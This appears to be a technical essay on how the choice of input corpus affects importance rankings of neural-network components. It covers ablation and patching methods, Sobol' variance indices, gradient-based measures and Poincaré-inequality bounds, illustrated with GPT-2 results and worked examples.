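# How the choice of inputs shapes which parts of a neural network look important

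## What a component-importance score measures, and where the inputs enter

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal computations. Much of this work starts with researchers scoring each part of a network by how much it matters to the output. They then study the parts with the highest scores and ignore or delete those with the lowest. To compute the scores, they run the network on inputs they choose, usually hundreds or thousands of texts or images, and a different choice of inputs may change the ranking.

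Global sensitivity analysis is the mathematical study of this problem in general form. It covers how a function's output varies with its inputs and how much of that variation each input accounts for. All its results depend on a probability distribution over the inputs. A ranking of network parts also depends on such a distribution, but the distribution is easier to overlook because it takes the form of a dataset.

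### One prompt

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Given this prompt, a language model computes a number, called a logit, for each token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. If the model completes the sentence correctly, "Rome" has a higher logit than "Paris".

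Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP block, a small network of neurons that works on one position at a time. Both read from a shared running sum, the residual stream, and add their output to it. GPT-2 small, an old model that remains the standard test case, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) study somewhat larger models, each with 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks in total and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

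A component is any part of the network whose output we can read and replace, such as a neuron, an attention head, an MLP block, a layer, or an expert (one of several parallel MLP blocks that some models route tokens to). Its activation is the value or vector it outputs on a given input, so the same head has different activations on "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".

An importance score also requires an output metric, f, which is a single number such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda trust such logit differences most, partly because a component that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged. Probabilities are less consistent, because a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is cruder still. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations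 Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested GPT-2 on addition problems and it scored 0.0%. Damaging the model can't lower that score, but it can still lower the log-probability of the right answer.

### The usual scores

Most scores come from ablation, in which the researcher overwrites a component's activation, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and records the change in f. Versions of ablation differ in the value that replaces the activation.

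Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Huang applied it to each of the 144 heads in turn, on a task where the model reads four words, then the first three again, and must supply the fourth. The intervention is easy to code incorrectly. One natural implementation overwrites a slice of the attention block's output after the block has mixed its heads together, so it doesn't isolate a single head. The scores from this faulty version had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the top five heads had no head in common. Huang acknowledges that even correct zero ablation has a weakness. All-zero activations never occurred in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar activation rather than the lost computation.

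Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over some reference set, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's activation on another input. Both keep the network closer to its normal states than zero ablation does, but they measure something narrower. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that these ablations delete only the information that varies across the reference distribution and preserve whatever is constant. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a known program instead of training it. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and the program fails, so the connection counts as necessary. Resample ablation replaces the information with an identical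 copy, so it assigns the connection no importance.

Activation patching is resample ablation with a carefully chosen second input. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs: one on a clean prompt, one on a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant signal, and one in which a component's activation is copied from one run into the other. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, and copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results for the same component. For example, if the output needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the output, but restoring only one of them doesn't repair it.

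Patching every component separately is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. For each component, it multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient, the rate at which f changes with that activation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports that one such method needs two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole model. These estimates are less precise than patching each component, because the rate of change at one point can poorly predict the effect of a large replacement.

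The scores that take the least computation involve no intervention. Engineers who prune models, that is, delete parts to make them smaller and faster, often rank neurons by activation statistics, such as how much a neuron's activation fluctuates over a small "calibration set" of text. Such a score measures the neuron's activity on that text, but doesn't show whether the model's output depends on the neuron.

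Interpretability researchers often turn the top of a ranking into a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is supposed to carry out a behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known example. It studies indirect object identification, the task of continuing prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and explains how GPT-2 small does this in terms of 26 attention heads in 7 classes.

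### Components as the inputs of a function

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats a network as a causal model in which the prompt is the only random quantity. The prompt comes from outside the model, drawn from some probability distribution, and determines every activation by fixed rules. Each component's activation is therefore a random variable. The output metric f is a function of these activations, so sensitivity analysis can measure how much of the variation in f involves each one.

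Researchers compute importance on a set of inputs called the probe corpus, whose distribution is P. In use, the model receives inputs from another distribution, the deployment distribution Q, which researchers usually know only in part.

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, carry the translation out. They replace a component's activation with the one it has on a second, similar prompt, record the new value f_swap, and compute

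E[(f − f_swap)²] / (2 Var f),

where E is the average over pairs of prompts and Var f is the variance of f over the prompts. Under ideal conditions this equals the component's total index, the share of the variance of f that involves the component, alone or in interaction with others. The change of score has consequences. On factual questions, the first MLP block of GPT-2 small ranks first among 24 attention and MLP blocks by this measure. Zero ablation ranks it ninth and a refined form of attribution patching thirteenth.

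In the textbook setting, an analyst can change one input and leave the others fixed. This does not hold exactly in a network, which computes its components in sequence, so changing an activation in layer 5 also changes activations in later layers. McGrath and colleagues separate the total effect of an ablation, which includes these later changes, from the direct effect, for which they hold all other components at their original values. The two effects can differ widely. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of a 7-billion-parameter model, later layers compensated for about 70% of the loss. A layer can therefore contribute a great deal in the intact network and still get a low ablation score.

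The other reason is that all activations depend on the same prompt and so vary together, whereas the classical theory assumes independent inputs. A swap combines one component's activation from the Louvre prompt with the rest from the Colosseum prompt, and there may be no single prompt that produces this combination. Guo and colleagues bound the resulting error with two terms, one for swaps that fail to be clean resamples and one for the dependence among components. Matching the two prompts more closely shrinks the first term but does not change the second. They also do not interpret any component whose estimated share of variance exceeds 1, since a true share cannot.

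### Where the distribution enters

Inputs enter an importance score most visibly through the set of prompts that researchers average over. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact patching effects for each prompt in GPT-2 small and found that a typical connection's effect had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. They describe importance as "not a fixed property of the component, but a random variable". An average over prompts is a legitimate summary of such a variable, but it weights each kind of prompt by how often it appears in the corpus.

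The replacement values also come from a distribution, and not always the same one. When "The Colosseum is in" is paired with "The Louvre is in", patching picks out components that handle the landmark, but pairing it with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" picks out components that register the language. In a corpus entirely in English, a component that registers only the language would get a resample score of zero, however heavily the output depends on it. Guo and colleagues measured an effect of this kind. When the two prompts differed in both subject and relation ("is a citizen of", "is owned by"), the first MLP block scored 0.214 and the attention block of a late layer scored 0.067. When the prompts shared their relation, the MLP block's score fell to 0.081 and the attention block's hardly changed, which closed most of the gap between them. For mean ablation, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025)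 recommends a reference set that matches the prompts in template and token position. The size of the set also matters. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit appeared steadily more faithful to the full model as they averaged over more prompts.

Inputs also affect the score through normalisation, though less obviously. Suppose a swap changes f by a mean square of 1. The formula above gives 0.5 on a corpus where f has variance 1, and 0.05 on a corpus where it has variance 10. All components share the divisor, so it cannot reorder them within one corpus, but it changes which components clear a fixed threshold and complicates comparing scores between corpora. With other normalisations, the order of dividing and averaging can matter. Wang and colleagues divided the average logit difference of their circuit by that of the full model. Miller and colleagues divided prompt by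 prompt and then averaged, and got substantially higher percentages from the same circuit.

Finally, many studies keep only the prompts on which the model succeeds, since there is little point in looking for the mechanism behind an answer the model does not give. McGrath and colleagues, for example, used factual prompts that their model could complete correctly. This filter changes P. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small solved 79.7% of indirect-object prompts, so keeping only the successes would discard about a fifth of the corpus, and that fifth may not resemble the rest. The filter also depends on the model. Two models that start from the same list of prompts end up with different probe corpora, so a comparison of their rankings reflects differences in both the models and the prompts.

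### Sampling noise and a change of corpus

A ranking can change because of sampling noise or because the input distribution has changed. Méloux and colleagues define a component's population score as its expected effect over the whole distribution of prompts and replacements. A study estimates this score from a finite sample, and sampling noise is the error in that estimate. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so if the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 prompts give a standard error of about 5% of the mean. That is enough to swap neighbours in a ranking, but more data will fix it. Changing the corpus from P to Q alters the population score itself, and more prompts from P cannot reveal the score under Q. Wu and colleagues make the same distinction between resampling variance, which comes from drawing a new batch from the same distribution, and rephrasing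 variance, which comes from using new sentence templates for the same task.

Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *GPrune-LLM*, measured how neuron rankings based on activation statistics change with a new sample and with a new corpus. When they drew a new sample from the same corpus, the median rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.98. When they switched between WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and PTB, a corpus of mostly newspaper text, it was 0.62. Some neurons kept their place while others moved a long way. The rank correlation of 0.974 that Huang reports between two halves of the copying dataset is therefore good evidence that 100 prompts suffice for that dataset, but it isn't evidence about other datasets.

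Noise can change a circuit more than a change of inputs does. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits by their overlap, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The mean overlap was 0.561 when they resampled the same data and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. A circuit includes only the connections that pass a cut-off, so small errors can add or remove borderline ones. Without measuring the noise, we cannot attribute a difference between two circuits to their corpora.

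A stable ranking does not necessarily capture how the network works. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) reports neuron-selection methods whose choices overlap by 0.94 to 0.99 between WikiText-2 and C4, a large collection of web text. The overlap is high because fixed properties of the weights, or the overall size of activations, dominate these scores. A ranking based only on the size of the weights would stay the same for any inputs because it doesn't use them.

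Heimersheim and Nanda take the strict position that activation patching supports no claim about behaviour outside the prompt distributions used. Taken literally, this would make every published ranking a fact about a network and a dataset together, but deployed models receive inputs from outside that dataset. Given a network, an output metric and a rule for replacing activations, how much can the ranking differ between input distributions P and Q, and when is the difference small enough to report the ranking as a property of the network? The answer may depend on the claim, because the exact order of a thousand components is far more likely to change with the inputs than the finding that one component matters a great deal or that another hardly matters.

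## Importance as a share of output variance

One way to score a component is by its share of the variation in f over a corpus. These shares are easy to define if each component simply adds its own contribution to f, but they need more care if one component's effect depends on the value of another, which is common in neural networks. The standard definitions, called Sobol' indices after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', assume that the components vary independently. Activations in a network do not, but this section starts with the independent case because the indices have their clearest meaning there.

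### Splitting the variance

Let X = (X_1, …, X_d) be the activations of d components on a random input. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables*, build the decomposition of f(X) from averages. It starts with the overall mean, f_0 = E[f]. Each component then gets a term of its own,

f_i = E[f | X_i] − f_0,

which is how far the average of f moves when component i takes a particular value. Each pair gets whatever its joint average contains beyond these:

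f_ij = E[f | X_i, X_j] − f_i − f_j − f_0.

Triples and larger sets follow the same pattern. The result is 2^d terms that add up exactly to f.

Independence makes these terms uncorrelated. To see why, hold X_1 fixed and average f_12 over X_2. The joint average E[f | X_1, X_2] becomes E[f | X_1], which is f_0 + f_1. The term f_2 averages to zero, because X_1 carries no information about X_2. What remains is f_0 + f_1 − f_1 − 0 − f_0 = 0. The interaction term therefore averages to zero at every value of X_1, so it cannot correlate with f_1. The same argument covers every other pair of terms, and the variance of f splits cleanly:

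D = Σ Var(f_i) + Σ Var(f_ij) + … + Var(f_12…d).

The first-order index S_i is Var(f_i) / D, the share of output variance that component i explains alone. The total index T_i is the share explained by all terms that involve i, including its interactions, so 0 ≤ S_i ≤ T_i ≤ 1. The total indices can add up to more than 1 because an interaction between two components counts in full towards both.

Here is an example small enough to work by hand. Three components A, B and C each take the value 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of one another, and

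f = 4AB + 2C.

For example, heads A and B might raise a logit difference f by 4 only when both are active, while head C adds 2 by itself. The mean of f is 2. When A is 1, f averages 3, and when A is 0, it averages 1, so A's own term is +1 or −1 and has variance 1. The same holds for B and C. Subtracting the mean and these three terms from f leaves an interaction term that is +1 when A and B agree and −1 when they differ, so it also has variance 1. The total variance D is therefore 4.

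All three components have a first-order index of 1/4, so S_i ranks them equal. But T_i is 1/2 for A and B and only 1/4 for C, because the interaction between A and B counts toward both of their totals. The gap would be larger if f depended only on whether A and B agree. Each would then have a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1, and a researcher who kept components with a high S_i would discard both. Analysts therefore use T_i to decide which components they can ignore.

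### Redrawing one component

T_i is a sum over up to 2^(d−1) terms, but we don't have to compute them separately. If we fix every component except i, only the terms that involve i still vary. Their combined variance is the total part, V_i = E[Var(f | all components but i)], and T_i = V_i / D.

Now draw component i a second time while the others stay fixed, and call the new set of activations X′. Given the others, f(X) and f(X′) are two independent draws from one distribution, and the expected squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance. Averaging over the other components gives

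T_i = E[(f(X) − f(X′))²] / (2D).

Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, call this the Sobol'–Jansen formula. In the example, a redraw changes A half the time. When it does, f changes by 4 if B is 1 and stays the same if B is 0. The mean squared change is 16/4 = 4. Dividing this by 2D = 8 gives 1/2, as before.

The numerator is a squared resample-ablation effect, provided the replacement comes from an independently drawn input, as it does in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). Many ablation studies instead average the signed change in f. Under an independent redraw, that average is zero for every component because f(X) and f(X′) have the same distribution, so increases and decreases cancel. Squaring the changes prevents this. In a real network, the signed average usually isn't zero, because the other activations still come from the original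 prompt and an activation from another prompt tends to worsen the answer to the original one.

### The least error without the component

Hart and Gremaud also interpret T_i as a prediction error, without any redrawing. Suppose someone has to predict f from every component except i, using any function they like. The prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the conditional mean, E[f | all components but i], and its error is V_i. T_i is therefore the smallest possible error as a fraction of D. In the example, someone who can't see A still predicts f perfectly when B is 0. When B is 1, f is either 2C or 2C + 4, so the best guess is 2C + 2 and the squared error is 4. The average error over both values of B is 2, which is half of D.

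This reading connects the index to the other kinds of ablation. Zero ablation and mean ablation replace the component with a constant c, so the ablated network is itself a prediction of f that doesn't use component i. Its error can't be smaller than V_i, and the excess has an exact form:

E[(f(X) − f(c, others))²] = V_i + E[(E[f | others] − f(c, others))²].

The second term is a penalty for choosing the constant badly. Setting A to 0 gives an error of 4, of which 2 is penalty. Setting A to its mean of 1/2 gives an error of 2, with no penalty. Mean ablation has no penalty when f is a straight-line function of the component, but otherwise the penalty can be large. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* searches for the best constant instead of using zero or the mean.

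Screening also needs an upper limit on the error from replacing a component with a constant, and the resampling formula gives one. Replacing a component with random draws from its own distribution produces a mean squared error of 2V_i on average, so at least one of those values, used as a constant, produces an error no larger than that. If T_i is 0.01, some constant can replace the component with a mean squared error of at most 2% of D. For several components at once, the total index of the group is at most the sum of the individual total indices, so a hundred components with indices of 0.001 jointly account for no more than a tenth of the variance. Both limits assume that the components are independent and hold only for inputs from P.

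### What an estimate costs

To estimate the indices, a researcher runs the model on N inputs and then, for each input, runs it d more times, redrawing a different component each time. This takes N(d + 1) evaluations, or N(d + 2) if the researcher also wants the first-order indices. With 500 prompts and the 24 attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, the total is 12,500 forward passes. With 229,376 neurons, the smallest number in the models that Li and Subramani studied, it is about 115 million. The main reason to look for a quantity that can bound T_i, such as the gradient-based measure ν_i, is to reduce this compute.

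Fairly few runs per component can be enough if only the ranking matters. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) tested eight formulas for T_i in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, using randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs. Jansen's estimator, which is the resampling formula applied to a finite sample, was among the best both for ranking the inputs and for approximating their indices. With 2 to 20 runs per input, its rankings had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones, and with 40 to 60 runs they were almost perfect. Several older formulas had a median correlation of about 0.35 and sometimes produced negative shares, which Jansen's estimator can't do because it is a sum of squares. The test slightly favours Jansen's estimator, since the "true" values came from a large run of the same formula.

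The input distribution also explained about 15% of the variation in the accuracy of Jansen's estimator, which did noticeably worse on skewed distributions. This is a concern for neurons because many are barely active on most inputs and strongly active on a few. A sample of 500 prompts may contain only a handful of the inputs that account for most of a neuron's index.

### From image regions to transformer blocks

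In deep learning, researchers used Sobol' indices to explain single predictions before anyone applied them to components. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) divided an image into an 11 by 11 grid and faded each of the 121 regions towards a blank value by a random amount. A region's total index was its share of the variance in the classifier's score, and one explanation took 3,936 forward passes. The fading amounts are exactly independent because the researchers draw them themselves.

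They also have to choose the distribution of those amounts, and this choice affected the results. For text, Fel and colleagues removed words instead of fading them, and by default each random mask removed about half the words in a review. They judged the resulting rankings by deleting the top-ranked words and measuring the classifier's remaining score, so lower is better. On the language model BERT, their two variants scored 0.662 and 0.598, worse than the 0.531 of a simple method that deletes one word at a time. When they kept the model and task the same but made the masks remove far fewer words, the score improved to 0.527.

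Guo and colleagues apply the indices to components inside the network with a method they call Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition. They treat each attention block and each MLP block as one component, which gives 24 components in GPT-2 small and 56 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger and more recent model. They intervene only at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer, and f is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one. For each of three tasks (recalling facts, indirect object identification and continuing a repeated pattern), they use 500 pairs of prompts. Each pair has a base prompt and a donor prompt, which supplies the replacement activation.

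The donor is one of the ten prompts most similar to the base in f and in the size of each layer's direct logit attribution, the amount that the layer writes directly towards the answer without passing through later layers. For every component, they compute a swap index, which is the resampling formula with the donor's activation as the redraw, and a zero index, which uses zeros instead. Their contrast is the swap index minus the zero index. They interpret a positive contrast as a sign that the component carries content specific to the prompt, and a negative one as a sign that the network depends more on the component's output being present than on what it contains.

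### The first MLP block

On factual recall, the first MLP block of GPT-2 small has a swap index of 0.181. The next highest is 0.044, for the attention block of layer 9 (counting from 0). The same MLP block ranks 9th of 24 under zero ablation, 11th under direct logit attribution and 13th under refined attribution patching. In one example, the model correctly completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", but when the block's activation is replaced with the one from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the right answer falls from 1st place to 95th. The block had the largest swap index in all three repetitions with different random seeds. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first attention block has the largest swap index instead.

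Guo and colleagues checked the ranking by keeping only the top components and zeroing the rest at the last token. Keeping the two components with the highest swap indices gave 70.0% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for the intact model. Keeping the top two under zero ablation gave 57.4%, slightly less than the 59.5% average for random pairs. With four components, the zero-ablation ranking gave higher accuracy than the swap ranking (78.0% against 75.4%), and with eight the two were practically equal. The swap ranking still retained more of the logit difference at every size.

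The swap accounts for only part of the jump from 9th place to 1st. When the researchers replaced the activation with its mean and scored the squared change, the first MLP block also came first, with 0.103 against 0.027 for the runner-up. The zero-ablation ranking in the pruning test instead averages the signed drop in the logit difference, so increases on some prompts cancel decreases on others. Much of the disagreement between the rankings may therefore come from squaring the effects.

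The index is also an average over prompts that give very different results. When Guo and colleagues computed it separately for each of 22 relations (kinds of fact), the first MLP block scored 0.93 on one, 0.57 on another, and below 0.10 on half of the 22. The block's score would be very different on a corpus with a different mix of facts.

### What the contrast measures

The first MLP block has a contrast of +0.103 on factual recall and −0.122 on indirect object identification, where the large positive contrasts are in the attention blocks of layers 9 and 10 (+0.446 and +0.237). Guo and colleagues conclude that a component's role depends on the task.

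The formula for replacement by a constant shows what lies behind the sign. If the swap is a clean redraw, the swap index equals T_i. The zero index equals half of T_i plus half the penalty for using zero as the constant, where the penalty is also a fraction of D. The contrast is then

(T_i − penalty) / 2.

It is positive when the component's variation over the corpus matters more than its typical distance from zero. This doesn't require extensive modelling assumptions about "content", and Guo and colleagues get nearly the same expression when they approximate f by a straight line.

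This suggests that the sign could change even if the first MLP block does the same thing in both tasks. The block is so early in the network that its activation at the last token probably depends mostly on that token. The factual prompts end in different words, such as "by" and "in", while indirect-object prompts like the one about John and Mary end in "to". The activation would therefore vary a good deal on the factual task and hardly at all on the indirect-object task. There, a swap would not reveal the network's reliance on the block, but zero ablation would, as with the position-carrying connection in Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer.

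The formula also weakens one of the robustness checks. Guo and colleagues repeated the contrast with mean ablation instead of zero ablation and again found positive values for the first MLP block and the layer-9 attention block. But mean ablation has almost no penalty when f is nearly linear in the component, so the contrast would be about T_i / 2, which is positive for any component that matters.

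### What the matched donors change

The resampling formula uses a fresh draw of component i and keeps everything else fixed. If the components depend on one another, the draw has to come from the distribution of component i given the others. Hart and Gremaud (2018) write the formula in this conditional form in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) connects a similar conditional replacement of a model's input features to the total index, and Guo and colleagues cite that paper as an analogy for their donors.

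The analogy is loose, because the donors match the base prompt on something else. They resemble it in f and in each layer's direct contribution to the answer, whereas the conditional formula requires a match in the activations of the other components. Matching on f is awkward in particular, since f is the quantity whose variance the index is supposed to divide up. Suppose f is a sum of independent, normally distributed components and every donor has exactly the same f as its base prompt. Knowing f already reveals part of component i, and reduces its variance from V_i to V_i(1 − T_i). The swap index then comes out as

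T_i(1 − T_i)

instead of T_i. A component responsible for 90% of the variance would score 0.09, the same as a component responsible for 10%. One responsible for all of it would score zero, because its activation in the donor would be identical.

The matching is too loose for this to happen on factual recall. When Guo and colleagues varied the donor pool from the single nearest prompt to the whole corpus, the first MLP block's index stayed between 0.124 and 0.189 with no clear trend. Random donors gave 0.167, against 0.152 for the usual ten neighbours in the same experiment. So the matching does little harm here, but it barely brings the swap closer to a conditional redraw. The published index is close to what ordinary resample ablation would give, and is safest read as a normalised squared resample effect.

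The swaps also appear not to be clean redraws. The zero index is always at least half of T_i, so a clean redraw can't give a swap index more than twice the zero index. For the first MLP block, the ratio of the swap index to the zero index is 2.31 in GPT-2 small, which could be sampling noise, and 5.37 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is much harder to explain that way. Some of the damage probably comes from putting an activation next to others that it never occurs with. Another test supports this. Guo and colleagues inserted Gaussian noise, which carries no content from any prompt, into GPT-2's first MLP block on the factual prompts, and the index was still 0.101, more than half of the 0.181 from matched donors.

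## Importance from gradients, and the inequalities that tie it to variance

Gradients take far less compute than resampling every component. One backward pass gives the rate at which f changes with each activation in the network. According to Kucherenko and Iooss, computing all these derivatives takes no more compute than four to six evaluations of f, however many components there are. For 500 prompts, that is equivalent to at most 3,000 forward passes, compared with about 115 million for resampling 229,376 neurons one at a time.

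However, a gradient only describes the effect of a very small change in an activation, while T_i depends on changes as large as those between inputs. A classical inequality connects the two only if the distribution of the activations meets certain conditions.

### From Morris screening to ν_i

Derivative-based measures developed from a method that the statistician Max Morris designed for simulations with too many inputs to study closely. The analyst lays a grid over the input space, picks a grid point at random, moves one input by a step Δ and records the elementary effect,

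[f(x_1, …, x_i + Δ, …, x_d) − f(x)] / Δ.

Doing this from R starting points takes R(d + 1) runs and gives the mean and standard deviation of each input's elementary effects. A large mean indicates an influential input, while a large standard deviation indicates that the input's effect depends on where it is measured, either because f is nonlinear in that input or because the input interacts with others. Positive and negative effects can cancel in the mean, so a later version of the method averages their absolute values.

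Morris's step is comparable in size to the whole range of the input, so the method misses any structure in f that is much finer than Δ. As Δ shrinks to zero, the elementary effect becomes a partial derivative. Squaring the derivative also prevents cancellation, and its average over inputs is the derivative-based measure

ν_i = E[(∂f/∂x_i)²].

If the activation is a vector, as it is for an attention head, the squared derivative becomes the squared length of the gradient with respect to that vector.

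ν_i depends on the scale of the activation. Suppose a neuron uses the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If we multiply its incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network still computes the same function and T_i stays the same, but the neuron's activations become ten times larger and its ν_i becomes a hundred times smaller. Ranking neurons by ν_i can therefore give different results for two networks that compute the same function. To bound T_i, we need to multiply ν_i by a factor that reflects how widely the activation varies.

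### The upper bound

This factor is the Poincaré constant. For a random variable X_i, it is the smallest number C_i such that every smooth function g satisfies the Poincaré inequality,

Var g(X_i) ≤ C_i E[g′(X_i)²].

Informally, if g has only gentle slopes where X_i takes its values, g can't vary much. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2018), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, derive the bound on T_i by applying this inequality to the sum of all the terms of f that involve component i. The same argument is a little shorter in terms of conditional variances:

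1. Fix every component except i at some values z. Now f is a function of x_i alone, so the Poincaré inequality gives Var(f | z) ≤ C_i E[(∂f/∂x_i)² | z].
2. Average both sides over z. The left side becomes the total part, V_i, and the right side becomes C_i ν_i.
3. Divide by D to get T_i ≤ C_i ν_i / D.

The first step of the proof uses independence. If the components are independent, X_i has the same distribution given any z, so one constant works for every z. Otherwise, both the distribution and the constant can change with z.

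Roustant and colleagues require only that integrating the derivative of f recovers f. This allows the kinks in a ReLU network, where the derivative doesn't exist, but rules out jumps. Accuracy on a single prompt, for example, jumps between 0 and 1 and has zero slope everywhere else. With accuracy as the output metric, ν_i would be zero for every component, even one that is essential to the model's accuracy. The output of a model that routes tokens to experts can also jump when a small change in an activation switches the expert.

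### The constants, and when the bound is exact

For a component with a uniform distribution on [0, 1], the constant is 1/π². To see this, write g as its mean plus a sum of cosine waves, a_k √2 cos(kπx) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The variance of g is the sum of the a_k². Differentiation multiplies the amplitude of the k-th wave by kπ, so

E[g′²] = π² Σ k² a_k² ≥ π² Σ a_k² = π² Var g.

The two sides are equal only if g consists of the first wave, half a cycle of a cosine spanning the interval. On an interval of length L, the constant is L²/π².

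For a normal distribution with variance σ², a similar argument with polynomials instead of cosines gives C_i = σ², with equality for straight lines. No distribution can have a constant smaller than its variance, because the function g(x) = x requires one at least that large. The constant is 1.22 times the variance for a uniform distribution and 4 times the variance for an exponential one. So if f is linear in component i, the bound is exact for a normal component and too high by these factors for a uniform or exponential one.

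Few other distributions have an exact formula, but Roustant and colleagues give a general upper estimate,

C_i ≤ 4 (sup F(x)(1 − F(x)) / ρ(x))²,

where F(x) is the share of inputs with an activation below x, ρ is the density and sup means the largest value over all x. This estimate is large whenever the density is very low at a point with plenty of inputs on both sides.

### Gaps and changes of scale

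The extreme case occurs when the distribution of activations has a gap. Suppose a component's activations are uniform on two intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. Let f equal 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second, with a smooth rise across the gap. The slope is zero at every activation that occurs, so ν_i = 0. But f has variance 1/4, all of it due to this component, so T_i = 1. Roustant and colleagues use this example to show that some distributions have no finite Poincaré constant.

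Activations could cluster this way if, for instance, a component takes one range of values on English text and another on computer code. The gradients within each cluster show how f responds to small changes there, but they may not reveal how f differs between the clusters. With a few inputs in the gap, the constant is finite but too large to be useful. If one input in a thousand falls in the gap, spread evenly across it, the same f with a straight ramp across the gap shows that C_i is at least 249, compared with 0.91 for activations spread evenly from 0 to 3. A random sample of 500 prompts has about a 61% chance of containing no inputs in the gap.

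Any finite corpus gives isolated activation values, so applying the bound assumes that they come from a distribution without gaps, which the sample alone can't establish. If a component's activations clearly form clusters, its total part V_i can be split in two. Gradients bound the variance within the clusters, and swapping activations between clusters measures the rest.

A cruder bound still holds when there is a gap in the range of activations. If the slope of f in component i is at most M in size everywhere between the lowest and highest activation, then V_i ≤ σ_i² M², where σ_i² is the variance of the activation. This follows from the resampling formula, because a swap from x to x′ changes f by at most M times the distance between them, and half the mean squared distance between two independent draws is σ_i². But M must also bound the slopes inside the gap, so the researcher needs to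 run the network on activations that no input produces.

Another problem is that rescaling the activations can change the bound without changing the total index. A total index stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of a component, since knowing the transformed value is equivalent to knowing the original. Replacing each activation by its percentile gives every component a uniform distribution, with the constant 1/π², but Roustant and colleagues show that it can also make the bound infinite. Let f = x_1 + x_2, where both components have standard normal distributions. Each has ν_i = 1 and C_i = 1, and D = 2, so the bound is 1/2, exactly equal to T_i. After the switch to percentiles, T_i is still 1/2 but ν_i is infinite, because near the 0th and 100th percentiles a tiny change in percentile corresponds to such a large change in activation that the mean squared slope diverges.

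### What small and large values permit

If the components are independent and the constant C_i is finite, a small ν_i is enough for screening. Roustant and colleagues suggest 5% as a possible threshold. If C_i ν_i / D is below 0.05, component i is involved in less than 5% of the variance of f on inputs from P, including through interactions. The converse doesn't hold, because a large ν_i can come from steep slopes that change f very little overall.

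Consider

f = x_1 + 0.1 sin(20π x_2),

where both components are uniform on [0, 1]. The first contributes a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. The second contributes a ripple that never moves f by more than 0.1 from its average, with a variance of 0.005. The total variance is 0.088, so T_1 is 0.94 and T_2 is 0.06. The slope with respect to x_1 is always 1, so ν_1 = 1. The slope with respect to x_2 swings between −2π and 2π, so ν_2 = 2π², or 19.7. Ranking by ν_i puts the components in the wrong order by a wide margin. The upper bounds are 1.15 for x_1 and 22.6 for x_2. Both exceed 1, so they add nothing to the fact that an index is a share.

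In the cosine series, a wave with k half-cycles contributes k² times as much to π^−2 E[g′²] as to the variance. The ripple completes 10 full cycles, or 20 half-cycles, between 0 and 1, so its upper bound of 22.6 is 20², or 400, times its true index of 0.057.

Ranking inputs by ν_i can also give the wrong order in less contrived functions. *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures: general links with Sobol' indices and numerical tests* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012) includes a standard test function with 20 inputs that follow several kinds of distribution. The third input has by far the largest ν_i, at 31,653, which gives an upper bound of 7.98 on its total index. Its actual total index is only 0.165, lower than the ninth input's 0.192, even though the ninth input's ν_i is only 2,250. Screening out unimportant inputs works much better on the same function. Four of the unimportant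 inputs, with total indices of at most 0.003, have upper bounds of at most 0.014.

For some functions, the upper bounds rank the inputs correctly. Kucherenko and Iooss give the example of a product of one-input functions, where each bound is 4.9 times the true index. The top input has a bound of 3.83 and an index of 0.79, but the ranking is still correct because every bound is too large by the same factor. The ν_i alone are not enough to tell whether f is such a function.

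### Lower bounds

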